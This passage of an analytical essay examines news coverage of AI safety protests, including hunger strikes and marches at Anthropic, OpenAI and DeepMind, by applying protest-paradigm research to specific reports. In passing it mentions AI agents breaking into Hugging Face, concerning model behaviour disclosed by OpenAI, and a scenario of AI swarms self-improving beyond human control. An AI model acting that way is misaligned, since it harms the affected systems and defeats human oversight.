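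The evidence behind these reasons comes mostly from other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give some reason to doubt the first, that people dismiss messages about death, because headlines about extinction slightly increased belief in the danger. People can accept a warning without acting on it, though. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their main article reports only beliefs about risks.

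Trippenbach and colleagues also use internet search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one episode, and searching for a phrase isn't political action. Someone who has just read a long article about extinction also may not need to search for it.

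Their most direct evidence is a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Such a test compares particular wordings, so a clumsy message about extinction could lose to a moving one about children even if the subjects were equally powerful. The people behind the test also already favoured the approach that won. An independent group would need to repeat it with several messages on each subject and check who later wrote to a politician or came to a meeting.

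In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk, but a YouGov poll in April 2026 found more fear of extinction than a similar poll had in late 2024. The paper's main point, though, was about how much the issue matters to people. The Argument's poll supports that point, because even voters who expected extinction rarely put AI among their top two issues. The success of local campaigns against data centres also fits the view that people act on harms close to home.

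The lowest-scoring message can still be the right one for some groups. A march needs only a few hundred people who care intensely, and the average response of 1,063 people is a poor guide to how those few hundred respond. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that people already active in AI safety responded to warnings of mortal danger, but consider them unusual.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and children will create demand for broader limits on AI, but campaigners who shift to these subjects may get narrower laws instead. A government could set an age limit for chatbots and fund retraining while leaving companies free to train more powerful models. That might satisfy most of the people the new messages had mobilised, without bringing about the pause that PauseAI wants.

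The strongest counterexample to their view is The Day After, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they agree roused the public. They reply that nuclear war was less abstract than an AI takeover, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, real incidents should make loss of control easier to imagine. But the polls after the Hugging Face break-in showed only small shifts in general opinion about AI.

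## How do news organisations usually report protests?

News stories about protests tend to focus on disruption, protesters' odd appearance and police action, and to include little about what the protesters want. This pattern, which media researchers call the protest paradigm, is common but far from universal. How closely a story follows it depends a good deal on the protesters' tactics, and also on their cause and the outlet's politics.

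The studies below cover protests about climate, race, immigration, war and genetically modified crops, not AI. But AI protesters use similar tactics and deal with the same newsrooms, so the findings are a reasonable guide to the coverage they can expect.

### Where the idea comes from

Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee set out the idea of the protest paradigm in a 1984 case study of Hong Kong. According to *Triggering the Protest Paradigm*, by a different Hong Kong researcher, Lee (2014), they saw the mainstream media as agents of social control that uphold existing norms and support established institutions. Newsroom management, daily routines and unexamined professional habits are enough to make reporters do this without orders.

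Douglas McLeod and James Hertog later listed the pattern's features. *News Coverage and Social Protest* (McLeod, 2007) groups them under five headings: the frame of the story, reliance on official sources, claims about public opinion, "delegitimization" (making a protest look pointless or irrational) and "demonization" (making it look dangerous).

McLeod and Hertog also proposed that the more radical a group is, the more closely its coverage will follow the paradigm. They judged radicalism by how much change a group seeks and how far its tactics break social norms. By that measure Stop AI is more radical than PauseAI.

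Protesters' tactics seem to affect news coverage more than their goals do. Boyle, McLeod and Armstrong compared the two in a 2012 study of American and international newspapers and found that tactics had the strongest influence on coverage, according to The Amplifier, a newsletter on media psychology. An earlier study of abortion protests also found that coverage of anti-abortion groups became more critical as their tactics intensified. If this holds for AI protests, PauseAI's rule against breaking the law should reduce hostile coverage of the group, however drastic its demand.

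### What the pattern looks like

The headline and opening paragraph are usually about disruption, such as an arrest, a blocked road or a clash with police. McLeod lists the "crime story", the "riot" and the "carnival" as common frames for radical protests, while few stories present a protest as one side of a debate.

An opinion article, Scientific American's *Here's Why the News Didn't Tell You What Protesters Really Wanted* (2024), counted the paragraphs in an Associated Press report on protests at Columbia University over the war in Gaza. Of the report's 27 paragraphs, 15 mentioned clashes, arrests, nuisance or rule-breaking, and one mentioned the issues the protesters were raising. The report was the top Google result for "Columbia protests" on 1 May 2024, so many people probably read it, but one report can't show how typical this coverage was.

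**Coverage focuses on appearance instead of argument.** In May 2011 several hundred people gathered at a field in Wetteren, Belgium, where university researchers and the chemical company BASF were testing genetically modified potatoes. The protesters planned to pull up the plants and replace them with organic ones. They objected to commercial influence on science and to industrial farming, and wanted a public debate about both. *Professional journalistic routines and the protest paradigm* (Reul, Paulussen and colleagues, 2016) analysed 121 articles about the protest and its aftermath in two quality newspapers and on an alternative news site.

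One of the newspapers, De Standaard, described drummers dressed in green and squatters dressed as clowns with potato noses. The other, De Morgen, wrote that someone held up the first potato plant "like a scalp". The clowns were there, and the organisers may well have hoped they would attract cameras. But a reader could learn a lot about the costumes without learning why the protesters opposed the potatoes.

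**Reporters rely on officials and the protest's target to explain what happened.** McLeod argues that when officials are the main sources, stories tend to reflect the views of powerful people. Both newspapers covering the Wetteren protest relied heavily on politicians, police and experts, and presented the scientists who ran the trial as victims.

Lee measured the influence of the target (the company, university or government that a protest is aimed at) in 1,767 articles from four Hong Kong newspapers between 2001 and 2012. Articles that included the target's response were more likely to mention violence or disruption, and protesters made up a smaller share of the people quoted. Lee suggests that a well-prepared target can steer a story in its favour. Reporters may also be more likely to ask for a response when a protest has caused trouble, although the link remained after Lee controlled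 for radical tactics.

McLeod nevertheless wants journalists to contact the targets of protests more often, because a story about protesters and police leaves out the people who could meet the protesters' demands. The reporter's questions matter because a company spokesperson can respond to the case for a pause or avoid it.

**News reports often leave out protesters' demands.** Danielle Kilgo and Summer Harlow studied 777 articles that 20 Texas newsrooms published about protests in 2017. Nieman Lab's *Riot or resistance* (2020) reports that about half the articles on anti-Trump, immigration, women's rights and environmental protests included substantial information on grievances and demands. Fewer than a quarter of the articles on protests against anti-black racism or the Dakota Access oil pipeline did.

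**Protest stories often use bystanders to represent the public.** Few cite an opinion poll. More often, McLeod writes, reporters or their sources generalise about what people think, or a story presents a passer-by's view as everyone's. Passers-by have not joined the protest and most know little about the issue, so their comments tend to make protesters look like an isolated minority. A driver delayed by a march on OpenAI may be angry about the delay but still agree with most Americans that AI is developing too fast.

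### Why newsrooms produce it

Most protests never become news. Wouters's *From the Street to the Screen* compared police records of demonstrations in Brussels from 2003 to 2010 with the newscasts of Belgium's biggest public and commercial television stations. The newscasts covered only 11% of the demonstrations. A protest's size had the most effect on whether it was covered, but disruptive and symbolic actions also improved its chances, because drama and pictures suit television.

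Small groups therefore have to choose between holding an orderly protest that gets little or no coverage and doing something dramatic that becomes the focus of the story. McLeod gives the example of an anti-pornography movement in Minneapolis, which the media largely ignored until demonstrators ransacked an adult bookshop.

Deadlines add to the problem because reporters who are short of time tend to rely on official sources for statements and figures, as Nieman Lab explains. A police press officer can confirm the number of arrests in one phone call, but a reporter needs more time to understand a proposed treaty on AI training and more space to explain it. The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Breaking away from the ‘protest paradigm’* also points out that clashes make dramatic stories that are easy to read.

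Journalists' idea of objectivity can have the same effect. They generally regard officials and experts as the most reliable sources, so quoting them looks professional rather than partisan. Reul and colleagues found that the two Belgian newspapers tried to present both sides of the argument but treated one as more authoritative. Especially in early coverage, the newspapers portrayed the scientists running the trial as knowledgeable and the protesters as emotional, even though some of the protesters were also scientists.

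A reporter's beat, the subject or institution they regularly cover, probably matters too, though this is a plausible guess and not a measured effect. A crime reporter knows the police press office and what the charges mean, while a technology reporter knows the companies and has probably heard the arguments about losing control of AI. They could easily write different stories about the same protest.

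Reporters don't always notice the pattern in their own work. *Perceptions versus performance* (Harlow and Kilgo, 2020) surveyed American journalists in four regions and compared their answers with their coverage. According to It's All Journalism, a podcast on which the two researchers discussed the study, the 100 journalists who responded thought they had covered protests well. But they quoted officials more than protesters in stories about racial justice protests, and some protest stories quoted nobody. Kilgo mainly blames newsroom norms and routines, though she thinks some journalists do it intentionally.

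Coverage can also change while a story is running. About a week after the potato protest, the university KU Leuven dismissed Barbara Van Dyck, a researcher who had supported it. De Morgen then began examining academic freedom and the influence of company money on research, which had concerned the protesters from the start. De Standaard published some criticism of the dismissal but still favoured the official view. The alternative site DeWereldMorgen had concentrated on the issues throughout, but it gave little space to the trial's supporters, so its readers also got a partial account.

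### Seven months of British climate coverage

On 1 January 2023 the British climate group Extinction Rebellion announced "We Quit", meaning it would temporarily stop disrupting the public. Just Stop Oil and Animal Rising continued their disruptive protests, so researchers could compare coverage of different tactics within one movement.

*The power of protest in the media* (Scheuch, Ortiz and Shreedhar, 2024) examines 412 online articles that the BBC and Britain's 15 most popular newspapers published between 1 November 2022 and 4 May 2023. Most came from a search for mentions of Extinction Rebellion. One researcher scored the tone of each article from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The researchers measured the amount of coverage by multiplying an article's length by the percentage of it that was about Extinction Rebellion, so an 800-word article that was half about the group would count as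 400 words.

| Compared feature | Amount of coverage per article | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rather than illegal action | More | More positive |
| Action in London rather than elsewhere | More | No clear finding |
| Action aimed at industry | More than for other targets | Less positive than for actions aimed at the public |
| Action aimed at government | No clear finding | The most negative of any target |
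| Conservative newspaper | More than in neutral outlets | More negative than in liberal or neutral outlets |

The newspaper's politics had a large effect. Conservative papers scored 0.52 points lower on tone than liberal ones, about a quarter of the scale, and 0.25 points lower than neutral outlets. They also made 0.2 to 0.3 more factual mistakes per article. The gap may be smaller for AI, which divides left and right less than climate change does.

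The finding that legal actions got more coverage does not necessarily contradict the idea that protesters need drama to be noticed, because the study measured how much each article said about Extinction Rebellion, not how many articles an action produced. Other groups carried out some of the illegal actions, and a long article about Just Stop Oil that mentioned Extinction Rebellion only in passing would get a low score. When the researchers looked only at articles focused on Extinction Rebellion, the differences between legal and illegal actions in the amount and tone of coverage were no longer statistically significant.

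A comparison of three protests in April 2023 found that the two disruptive ones each drew at least as much coverage as the peaceful one, and that the tone was consistently more negative. The peaceful protest was Extinction Rebellion's The Big One, which brought tens of thousands of people to central London over several days. In the disruptive protests, Just Stop Oil interrupted a major snooker tournament and Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National horse race. The smaller of these two protests involved two people.

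Disruption brought attention but also less favourable coverage, at least in these cases. Both disrupted events were already on television, and the Grand National had 7.5 million viewers, whereas protesters who block the door of an AI company on an ordinary morning have no such audience.

Peaceful protest didn't guarantee favourable coverage either. The average tone was negative for all three events. Coverage of The Big One was most favourable in articles that also mentioned the London Marathon, held the same weekend, because many people had feared that protesters would disrupt the race, and they didn't.

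Extinction Rebellion's change of tactics did not improve its press coverage either. The average tone of all articles went from −0.13 before "We Quit" to −0.21 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Among articles focused on the group, it fell to −0.27, a statistically significant drop. Scheuch and colleagues suggest that activists' actions have little effect on the tone of coverage, partly because conservative outlets outnumber liberal ones among Britain's largest. Four months may also be too short a time for a group to lose a reputation built over years.

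### Where the pattern breaks down

Some causes get better coverage than others. *Protests, Media Coverage, and a Hierarchy of Social Struggle* (Kilgo and Harlow, 2019) examined sixteen American newspapers and found that coverage of protests about racism against Black and Indigenous people followed the protest paradigm more closely than coverage of protests about immigrants' rights, health or the environment. Kilgo and Harlow call this ranking a "hierarchy of social struggle". The cause may not fully explain the difference, because a protest against the police is more likely to involve a confrontation with them, and the police are then both the target and the usual official source.

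Large, peaceful protests with powerful allies can avoid much of this pattern. On 1 May 2006, immigrants and their supporters marched across the United States. McLeod read 33 articles and nine letters that the Los Angeles Times published around that date, and found no sign of the "riot" frame. The newspaper interviewed many marchers, described the day as a celebration and reported that traffic was lighter than on a normal working day. McLeod attributes this coverage to the size of the marches, their peacefulness, employers' need for immigrant labour and the large number of immigrants in the city. But no article explained the immigration debate in detail. AI marches are also peaceful, but they are easier to ignore because they draw only a few hundred people.

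In Hong Kong the pattern was weak overall. Only 10.4% of Lee's articles mentioned disruption, violence, injuries or arrests in the headline or first paragraph. In articles that quoted anyone, protesters made up about half the sources on average. Most of the protests were orderly, which helps to explain the 10.4% figure. But Lee also found that the pattern weakened between 2001 and 2012, as protest became more common and the public grew more used to it. *Newspapers and Protest*, by Boyle, McCluskey and colleagues, found a similar decline between 1960 and 1999, as coverage gradually treated protests as less deviant.

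In Hong Kong, articles about radical actions, among which Lee counts hunger strikes, were still more likely to mention disruption and quote critical outsiders. But together, the factors Lee tested, including tactics, topic and newspaper, explained only about 5% of the variation in whether articles opened with disruption, so they allow only a rough guess at how a particular story will begin.

An outlet's relationship with those in power may matter more than whether it is left-wing or right-wing. *Protesting the Paradigm* (2016), a comparison of Brazil, China and India, found that news organisations allied with the government of the day were more likely to follow the pattern, whatever their ideology. Li (2024) also concludes that alignment with authority is critical. The 2016 study found little mockery of protesters' appearance and little use of eyewitnesses, but it found an imbalance of sources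 in all three countries. Some of the listed features may therefore be more typical of American or European coverage than of coverage worldwide.

Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets do not always grow further apart in how they cover protests. In Germany, as protest coverage accumulated, right-leaning outlets became more favourable towards the climate group Fridays for Future while left-leaning outlets became less favourable, according to *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*.

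The tactics that get local coverage can also differ from those that get national coverage. Scheuch and colleagues cite research in North Carolina which found that environmental groups that lobbied and avoided confrontation got more local coverage than those that did not. Lee cites a study of American newspapers which found that the paradigm was stronger in less pluralistic communities, perhaps because these communities have fewer established ways to settle conflicts and residents expect their newspaper to protect consensus. A small-town campaign against a data centre could therefore get more local coverage by lobbying and avoiding confrontation, or it could get coverage that closely follows the paradigm.

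Critics question the concept of the protest paradigm as well as how widely it applies. *A New Protest Paradigm* (2023) argues that researchers should pay more attention to the media's own place in hierarchies of power, and should say what good coverage of protests against injustice would look like. Others doubt the measurements. *Measuring the Protest Paradigm*, a preprint, applied two automated methods to news agency reports from Latin America and southern Europe. The results largely matched on concrete themes such as violence, but often differed on whether a report presented protesters as troublemakers or their cause as a righteous struggle. Findings about whether headlines mention arrests are therefore more dependable than findings about how stories portray protesters or their cause.

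### Six questions to ask about a protest story

The features of the paradigm can serve as a checklist for coverage of any protest, including AI protests. A story that has many of them isn't necessarily biased. If protesters smashed windows, a reporter has good reason to begin with that, and a 150-word item has no room for background. Lee found that articles quoting only protesters tended to be short, so a story may be one-sided because it was written in a hurry.

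1. **What leads the story?** Look at the headline and first paragraph. They may be about an arrest, a costume, a traffic jam or the protesters' message.
2. **Does it state the demand?** "Anti-AI protest" doesn't count. "A pause if every other major laboratory also pauses" does.
3. **Does it give a reason?** A reader should be able to explain why the protesters want a pause, even if the reason seems mistaken.
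4. **Whom does it quote?** Count the protesters, police, company representatives, independent experts and passers-by. Check whether the company responds to the demand or only to the disruption.
5. **How does it count the crowd?** Turnout figures for one protest can differ widely, as they did in San Francisco. A careful story says who counted and when.
6. **What context does it supply?** Wouters (2015), in *Reporting demonstrations*, distinguishes episodic coverage, which describes the event, from thematic coverage, which deals with the issue behind it. Check how far down any context comes. In an Associated Press story about a protest in St. Louis, readers had to get through 13 paragraphs to learn that most demonstrators there were law-abiding, as Nieman Lab points out.

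## How have marches and hunger strikes at AI companies been reported?

Journalists who cover these protests usually report what the protesters want, which is better coverage than research on the protest paradigm might suggest, although headlines often focus on fasting and arrests. Reports of the same day's events can still give readers quite different ideas of what people were protesting about.

The comparison below applies the six questions (on lead, demand, reasons, sources, crowd figure and context) to about thirty selected articles. Because the articles are not a representative sample, they can show how accounts of the same event differ, but not how common each kind of account is.

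### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 1 September 2025, and Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge were among the outlets that covered them, according to Morgan. Coverage tended to lead with the fasts. Wilkins's *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic’s Headquarters* put Reichstadter's call to stop the AI race just below the headline. Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Literally Starving Themselves* had a more lurid headline, but explained that Reichstadter had delivered a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, demanding an immediate halt to frontier AI development.

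The protesters partly chose this emphasis themselves. Reichstadter's chalkboard began with "Hunger Strike Day 1" before mentioning the race to general intelligence, and he changed the number as the days passed. A running count suits news sites because they can report a new day of the strike even if nothing else has happened.

News coverage also reported the protesters' demands, though not always accurately. Thubron (2025), in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*, opened with "WTF?!" but then explained what artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are and distinguished between the two men's demands. Reichstadter wanted Amodei to stop all work on frontier AI. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would release no more frontier models if the other laboratories also stopped.

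The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) treated the two men's demands as the same, attributing Trazzi's condition to both. Its headline also went further than either man did, because an end to AI would include the chatbots people already use, while the men objected to the race to build more powerful systems.

Reports also differed on what Trazzi wanted DeepMind to stop. Thubron and Gadget Review wrote that it was releasing models, while The San Francisco Standard wrote that it was developing them. The difference matters to campaigners because they want to stop the training of more powerful models as well as their release.

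Reports differed on the number of hunger strikers. Thubron and Gadget Review mentioned two, while the Standard counted three because Denys Sheremet had joined Trazzi in London. When the Standard's reporter visited Reichstadter on 12 September, Trazzi had already stopped, after a fainting episode and on the advice of two doctors. The next morning the reporter listened as Reichstadter coached Sheremet over FaceTime on vitamins and electrolytes. The article also mentions Reichstadter's last dinner, chicken and pasta. Such details make a protester easier to sympathise with, but they leave less space for his argument.

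Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, and these reports all date from roughly the first two weeks, but they are too few to show that the press lost interest. Morgan's long profile appeared in February 2026, almost five months after the fast ended. It describes Reichstadter's silver-framed glasses and calls him "almost frail", the kind of attention to appearance that media researchers warn about. But Morgan also went hiking with him and reported how he came to fear AI, which few daily news stories have room to cover.

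Neither company responded to the hunger strikes, according to Morgan. Reporters therefore had no material from the companies, but they had plenty from the protesters, including posts on X and the online forum LessWrong.

Elliot Callender's fast in November 2026 produced a similar headline. Tom's Hardware reported that he was on his third day and might continue for more than 40, and quoted him as saying that this would be "bad press for Anthropic". The article is jokey in places, but it covers both sides of the debate. Supporters of recursive self-improvement argue that if one company or country stops, another will carry on, possibly one with a worse human rights record. Callender proposes a treaty in response, and the writer explains why such a treaty would be hard to enforce. None of the 2025 reports above gave the opposing case in such detail.

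### Dozens, hundreds or 400?

On 21 March 2026, Stop the AI Race marched past three AI companies in San Francisco. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported "dozens" of protesters. *Hundreds of protesters march to OpenAI & Anthropic offices in US* (Mudgal, 2026), a summary of a few sentences for an Indian news app, credited Republic World as its source but changed "dozens" to "hundreds".

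The figure of nearly 200 came from Trazzi, who organised the march and so had a motive to count generously. Futurism was careful to attribute to Trazzi the further claim that this was the biggest AI safety protest in American history. "Dozens" and "hundreds" can both just about describe a crowd of nearly 200, but a reader would picture a much smaller march from "dozens".

The march of 11 July was larger. Hindustan Times put it at over 200 people and Financial Express at about 400. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), a picture story for the local news site Mission Local, reported "hundreds". Hunter was there and so had a better view of the crowd's size than someone rewriting the story in another country, but "hundreds" fits both figures and doesn't show which was closer.

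The banners in Hunter's pictures read "Stop the AI race", "Pause AI" and "AI is not inevitable". A reader who only looked at the pictures would learn the demand, but not why anyone wanted a pause or that Trazzi's group would accept one only if every major laboratory joined in.

Financial Express quoted that condition in full in its second paragraph, but its headline was about "workers" and students protesting "as layoffs surge". This suggests that people who had lost their jobs were marching against the companies responsible. According to the article, however, the workers were people working in AI. The article lists nine slogans from the march, including "Survival over profits" and "In a race off a cliff no one wins", and none of them mentions jobs.

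Some marchers complained about job cuts, but the Financial Express headline presented this secondary grievance as the subject of the protest. Someone who read only the headline would have taken the march for a labour dispute. Financial Express is an Indian business newspaper, and its editors may have thought that technology jobs would interest their readers more than the risk of human extinction.

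The march of 17 September had far fewer people. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported "dozens", while Torrez counted about two dozen that morning at the rally outside the Dreamforce technology conference. These may be the same number, since "dozens" can mean as few as 24. People could also have joined or left as the march went from OpenAI's headquarters to the conference and then to City Hall.

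Africanews covered the small crowd's demands in detail, including its calls for a pause until stronger safeguards were in place, a treaty and a local state of emergency, and its appeal to employees to leave OpenAI and Anthropic. It conveyed the crowd's reason by quoting a slogan chalked on the pavement, "Extinction is on the table", and noted that OpenAI had just disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. The article included no response from the companies to the protesters' demands.

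The organisers chose a day during Dreamforce, which had brought about 43,000 people to the city and included Amodei and Sam Altman among its speakers. Reporters interested in either man had a reason to notice the two dozen protesters outside. Orderly protests seldom make the news, but peaceful groups can partly get around this by protesting at events that journalists already plan to cover.

Some coverage does ridicule the protesters. Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, wrote about a small AI protest for Hot Air, a conservative American opinion site, on 26 September. The headline stresses the protest's odd appearance and suggests that the concern isn't genuine, both of which are features of the protest paradigm. Protesters who bring robots presumably want to attract attention, as the clowns at the Belgian potato field did, but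 they risk people noticing only the spectacle.

### London

More than 300 people joined the London march of February 2026, making it larger than the San Francisco march a month later. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* apparently referred to the London march in a single clause, which mentioned hundreds of people marching at DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. It focused mainly on a smaller protest outside OpenAI in San Francisco the following week, where people chanted against robot wars and a surveillance state.

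The smaller protest had advantages unrelated to its size. Platformer's writer could attend, and the protest coincided with a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic that was already major news. The article describes employees avoiding eye contact as they walked past the chanting crowd, and its subheading calls the movement's politics "half-formed". That may be a fair judgement of a protest about several things, but it would be less fair to PauseAI, which has asked for much the same thing since 2023.

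An American newsletter's coverage doesn't show how British newspapers treated the London march. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak covered PauseAI's later London march, in November, and put the demand for a pause in its headline. It also described the agents that had broken into Hugging Face, to show readers what the marchers feared. Journalists' distance from a protest doesn't seem to determine how well they explain its cause.

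### Two cities on 19 November 2026

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters and outside the exchange in New York. Police arrested about four people in each city.

*Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, put the arrests in its headline and one-sentence first paragraph. Its second paragraph described the fear that AI could threaten humanity and that laboratories might do research with models they can't control. Readers of the Associated Press story on St. Louis had to get through 13 paragraphs to reach the argument.

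KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* covered the day in chronological order, starting with a rally of former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers and other residents who wanted the public to demand more regulation. It then described the arrests, which came after members of Stop AI sat down in front of the doors at noon. KTVU said police acted at the request of the building's owner, took the four protesters to a station and issued citations. These details make the arrests sound fairly routine. The report made one clear mistake in placing Anthropic's debut on the New York Stock Exchange.

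UA.News reported a much smaller San Francisco crowd than KQED did. Timing may also help explain the difference, since the UA.News count was from 11 a.m. and the blockade started at noon.

IBTimes UK opened its report with the call for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) and mentioned the arrests near the middle, crediting KQED. Africanews' *US* (2026) didn't mention arrests. It opened with the placards and a chant about artificial superintelligence (ASI), "ASI is not a race, build it at a human pace". The article treats the chant's call for slower development and the prohibition demanded on the "Ban RSI" signs as parts of one message, although polls suggest that slower development has much more public support than a ban.

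The New York protest was mostly about issues other than recursive self-improvement. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) began with the arrests and then explained how shares in companies like Anthropic end up in public pensions. It went on to discuss surveillance and the use of Claude in the war with Iran, but didn't mention recursive self-improvement or the protest in San Francisco.

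Mother Jones opened its story with Anthropic's advertisements in Times Square and admirers of Amodei waiting by a side door of the exchange. It reached the arrests only after a long interview about the 2008 crash. It also reported that Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, had written to Anthropic in October asking it to pause the share sale because of safety concerns. Levine's letter brought AI safety into a story that was otherwise about money. It also supported the protesters, whereas the usual worry is that official sources speak against them.

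Descriptions of the arrests differed in tone. Wilkins wrote that four protesters "rushed to block" the front door before police took them away. *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square* (Pak, 2026), a photographer's account, described a sit-in at the entrance after the rally. Both could be accurate, since the protesters may have hurried to the door and then sat down. But "rushed" suggests a scuffle, while "sit-in" recalls the civil rights movement.

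Reporters also reported different messages from the same speaker. Pak wrote that Aber Kawas, a newly elected state senator, spoke about the part Anthropic's AI had played in the killing of schoolchildren in the Iran war. In UA.News' summary of the Guardian's report, Kawas said that investment in AI came at the expense of investment in people. Other speakers in Pak's account talked about the environment and health care. Speakers raised so many grievances that reporters had to choose which to cover, and their choices largely determined what the protest seemed to be about.

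| Report | City | Main concerns | Where the arrests come | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQED | Mostly San Francisco | Threat to humanity, recursive self-improvement, a possible AI bubble | Headline | Over 100 |
| KTVU | San Francisco | Recursive self-improvement, regulation | Around the middle | No figure |
| IBTimes UK | Mostly San Francisco | Recursive self-improvement | Around the middle | More than 100 |
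| Africanews | San Francisco | Human control, regulation | Not mentioned | No figure |
| Wilkins | New York | Pensions, surveillance, war | Headline | No figure |
| Mother Jones | New York | Pensions, a repeat of 2008 | Late | A few dozen |
| Common Dreams | New York | Pensions, the power of rich investors | Headline | No figure |
| Pak | New York | Environment, war, health care | Headline | Several dozen |
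| UA.News | Both | Regulation, surveillance, recursive self-improvement | First paragraph | About 30 in New York; about three dozen in San Francisco by 11 a.m. |

In reports of the day, Anthropic's value ranged from $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion. The share price changed by the hour, and some writers used the opening value while others used a later one. Differences in crowd figures may be just as innocent, but there is no record to check them against, as there is for stock prices.

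### What recursive self-improvement meant

The reports also differed on whether recursive self-improvement had already begun. KQED placed it in the future, calling it the idea that AI "could autonomously build and design its own successor". KTVU said that AI companies "are using" it, then quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that the companies were planning to automate the process. Tom's Hardware described it as a loop in which a model repeatedly tests and improves itself, and considered it a safe bet that nearly every leading laboratory did this.

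To judge whether the protesters were being reasonable, a reader would need to know which definition the protesters meant. KQED's definition covers something the companies say they haven't done yet, while the Tom's Hardware definition covers much of what they do every day.

### The company's own warnings

Reporters could use Anthropic's public documents to include the company's views without waiting for a spokesperson. IBTimes UK cited its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, in which Anthropic acknowledged that it would not be safe to let AI systems design their next generations without supervision. KQED quoted a statement from the company's website that the technology was not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

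Such passages suggest that the company also thinks unsupervised self-improvement is dangerous, which makes the protesters look less like outsiders with a strange fear. The remaining dispute is whether Anthropic can be trusted to keep its own research under supervision or needs a law to make it do so.

Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* highlighted a different passage from the same filing, about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next and gives the company an advantage over its competitors. Anthropic presented AI-assisted development to investors as both a strength and a danger, so an article that quoted both passages would have given readers a fuller account.

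Mint covered a public statement against Anthropic rather than a protest. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the statement on the eve of the share sale, with signatures from two Nobel laureates and several well-known people in AI. Mint reported the statement's accusations in detail, including that Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate and had tried to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York. None of the protest reports in the table examined the company's conduct on these points as closely.

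A written statement has some advantages over a protest in press coverage. It involves no arrests, costumes or traffic, so reporters have little to describe except the argument. Famous signatories also make it newsworthy, although a Nobel Prize in physics or economics doesn't make someone an expert on AI. Marchers without famous names among them have to attract attention in some other way.

### Did former employees help the argument get through?

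Several former AI lab employees spoke in San Francisco on 19 November, and reports that quoted them tended to explain the argument more fully. Kokotajlo, for example, described to KTVU's audience how control of AI might be lost, asking them to picture a swarm of AIs that write code, run experiments, share the results and train new AIs.

KTVU's earlier report, *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, covered the February 2025 protest and quoted no former employees. It mentioned human extinction in the first sentence and included Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban. It also quoted an unnamed protester who said that nobody could prove a smarter-than-human system would stay safe. But it didn't explain how such a system might escape control, and much of the rest was about the death of a former OpenAI employee.

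KTVU's November report shows the same contrast. It gave a long explanation of the first rally, which included the former researchers, but for the second, held by Stop AI, it reported only the arrests and a few short quotations. Katja Grace made a serious argument there, that giving AIs more power is dangerous because people can't tell what they want, but the report gave it only a sentence.

Journalists prefer expert sources, so protesters can benefit when former employees join them. A reporter can then quote a protester who is also an expert and has built the models. Kokotajlo has also testified before Congress and is presumably used to explaining the subject to newcomers.

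The fuller report may have had causes other than his presence. The San Francisco rally had a single demand, which is easier to explain than a list, and the largest share sale in history made editors willing to give the rally space. Stop AI also blocked a door, so its tactics as well as its speakers could explain the shorter coverage. Reports can also give the demands at length without quoting former employees, as Africanews did in September 2026 and Thubron did in 2025.

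News coverage can also focus on a well-known defector personally. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an interview by the news agency AFP, included Jacob Coxon's argument that self-improvement might compress decades of AI research into months. It also reported that he sometimes stared into space, that he still holds shares in OpenAI, that he had told an audience at Stanford "I like money, bro", and that after public ridicule he promised to donate the shares' value to AI safety organisations.

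Readers have a right to know about a speaker's financial interests. But the article didn't point out that his run counter to his argument, since shares in OpenAI would probably lose value if governments banned what he wants them to ban. His mood is even less relevant than his finances to whether he is right.

Protesters' closeness to the companies may also weaken a protest. Tadepalli (2026) wrote in *The pro-Anthropic protest* that the San Francisco rally was too friendly to Anthropic. Some signs were in-jokes, such as "What did METR see?", a reference to an organisation that tests AI models. Another sign reminded Anthropic of its promise not to push the frontier. One speaker called out "shut it down!" and then returned to the microphone to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli feared that all this "looks like a family squabble" to a reporter.

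The coverage gives limited support to that fear. Africanews quoted signs that anyone who knew what RSI stood for could understand, and KQED, KTVU and IBTimes UK presented the danger as a threat to the public. Reporters seem to have left out the in-jokes. Tadepalli may still be right that a blunter rally would have sounded more urgent, but we can't tell from these reports.

### Local and national coverage

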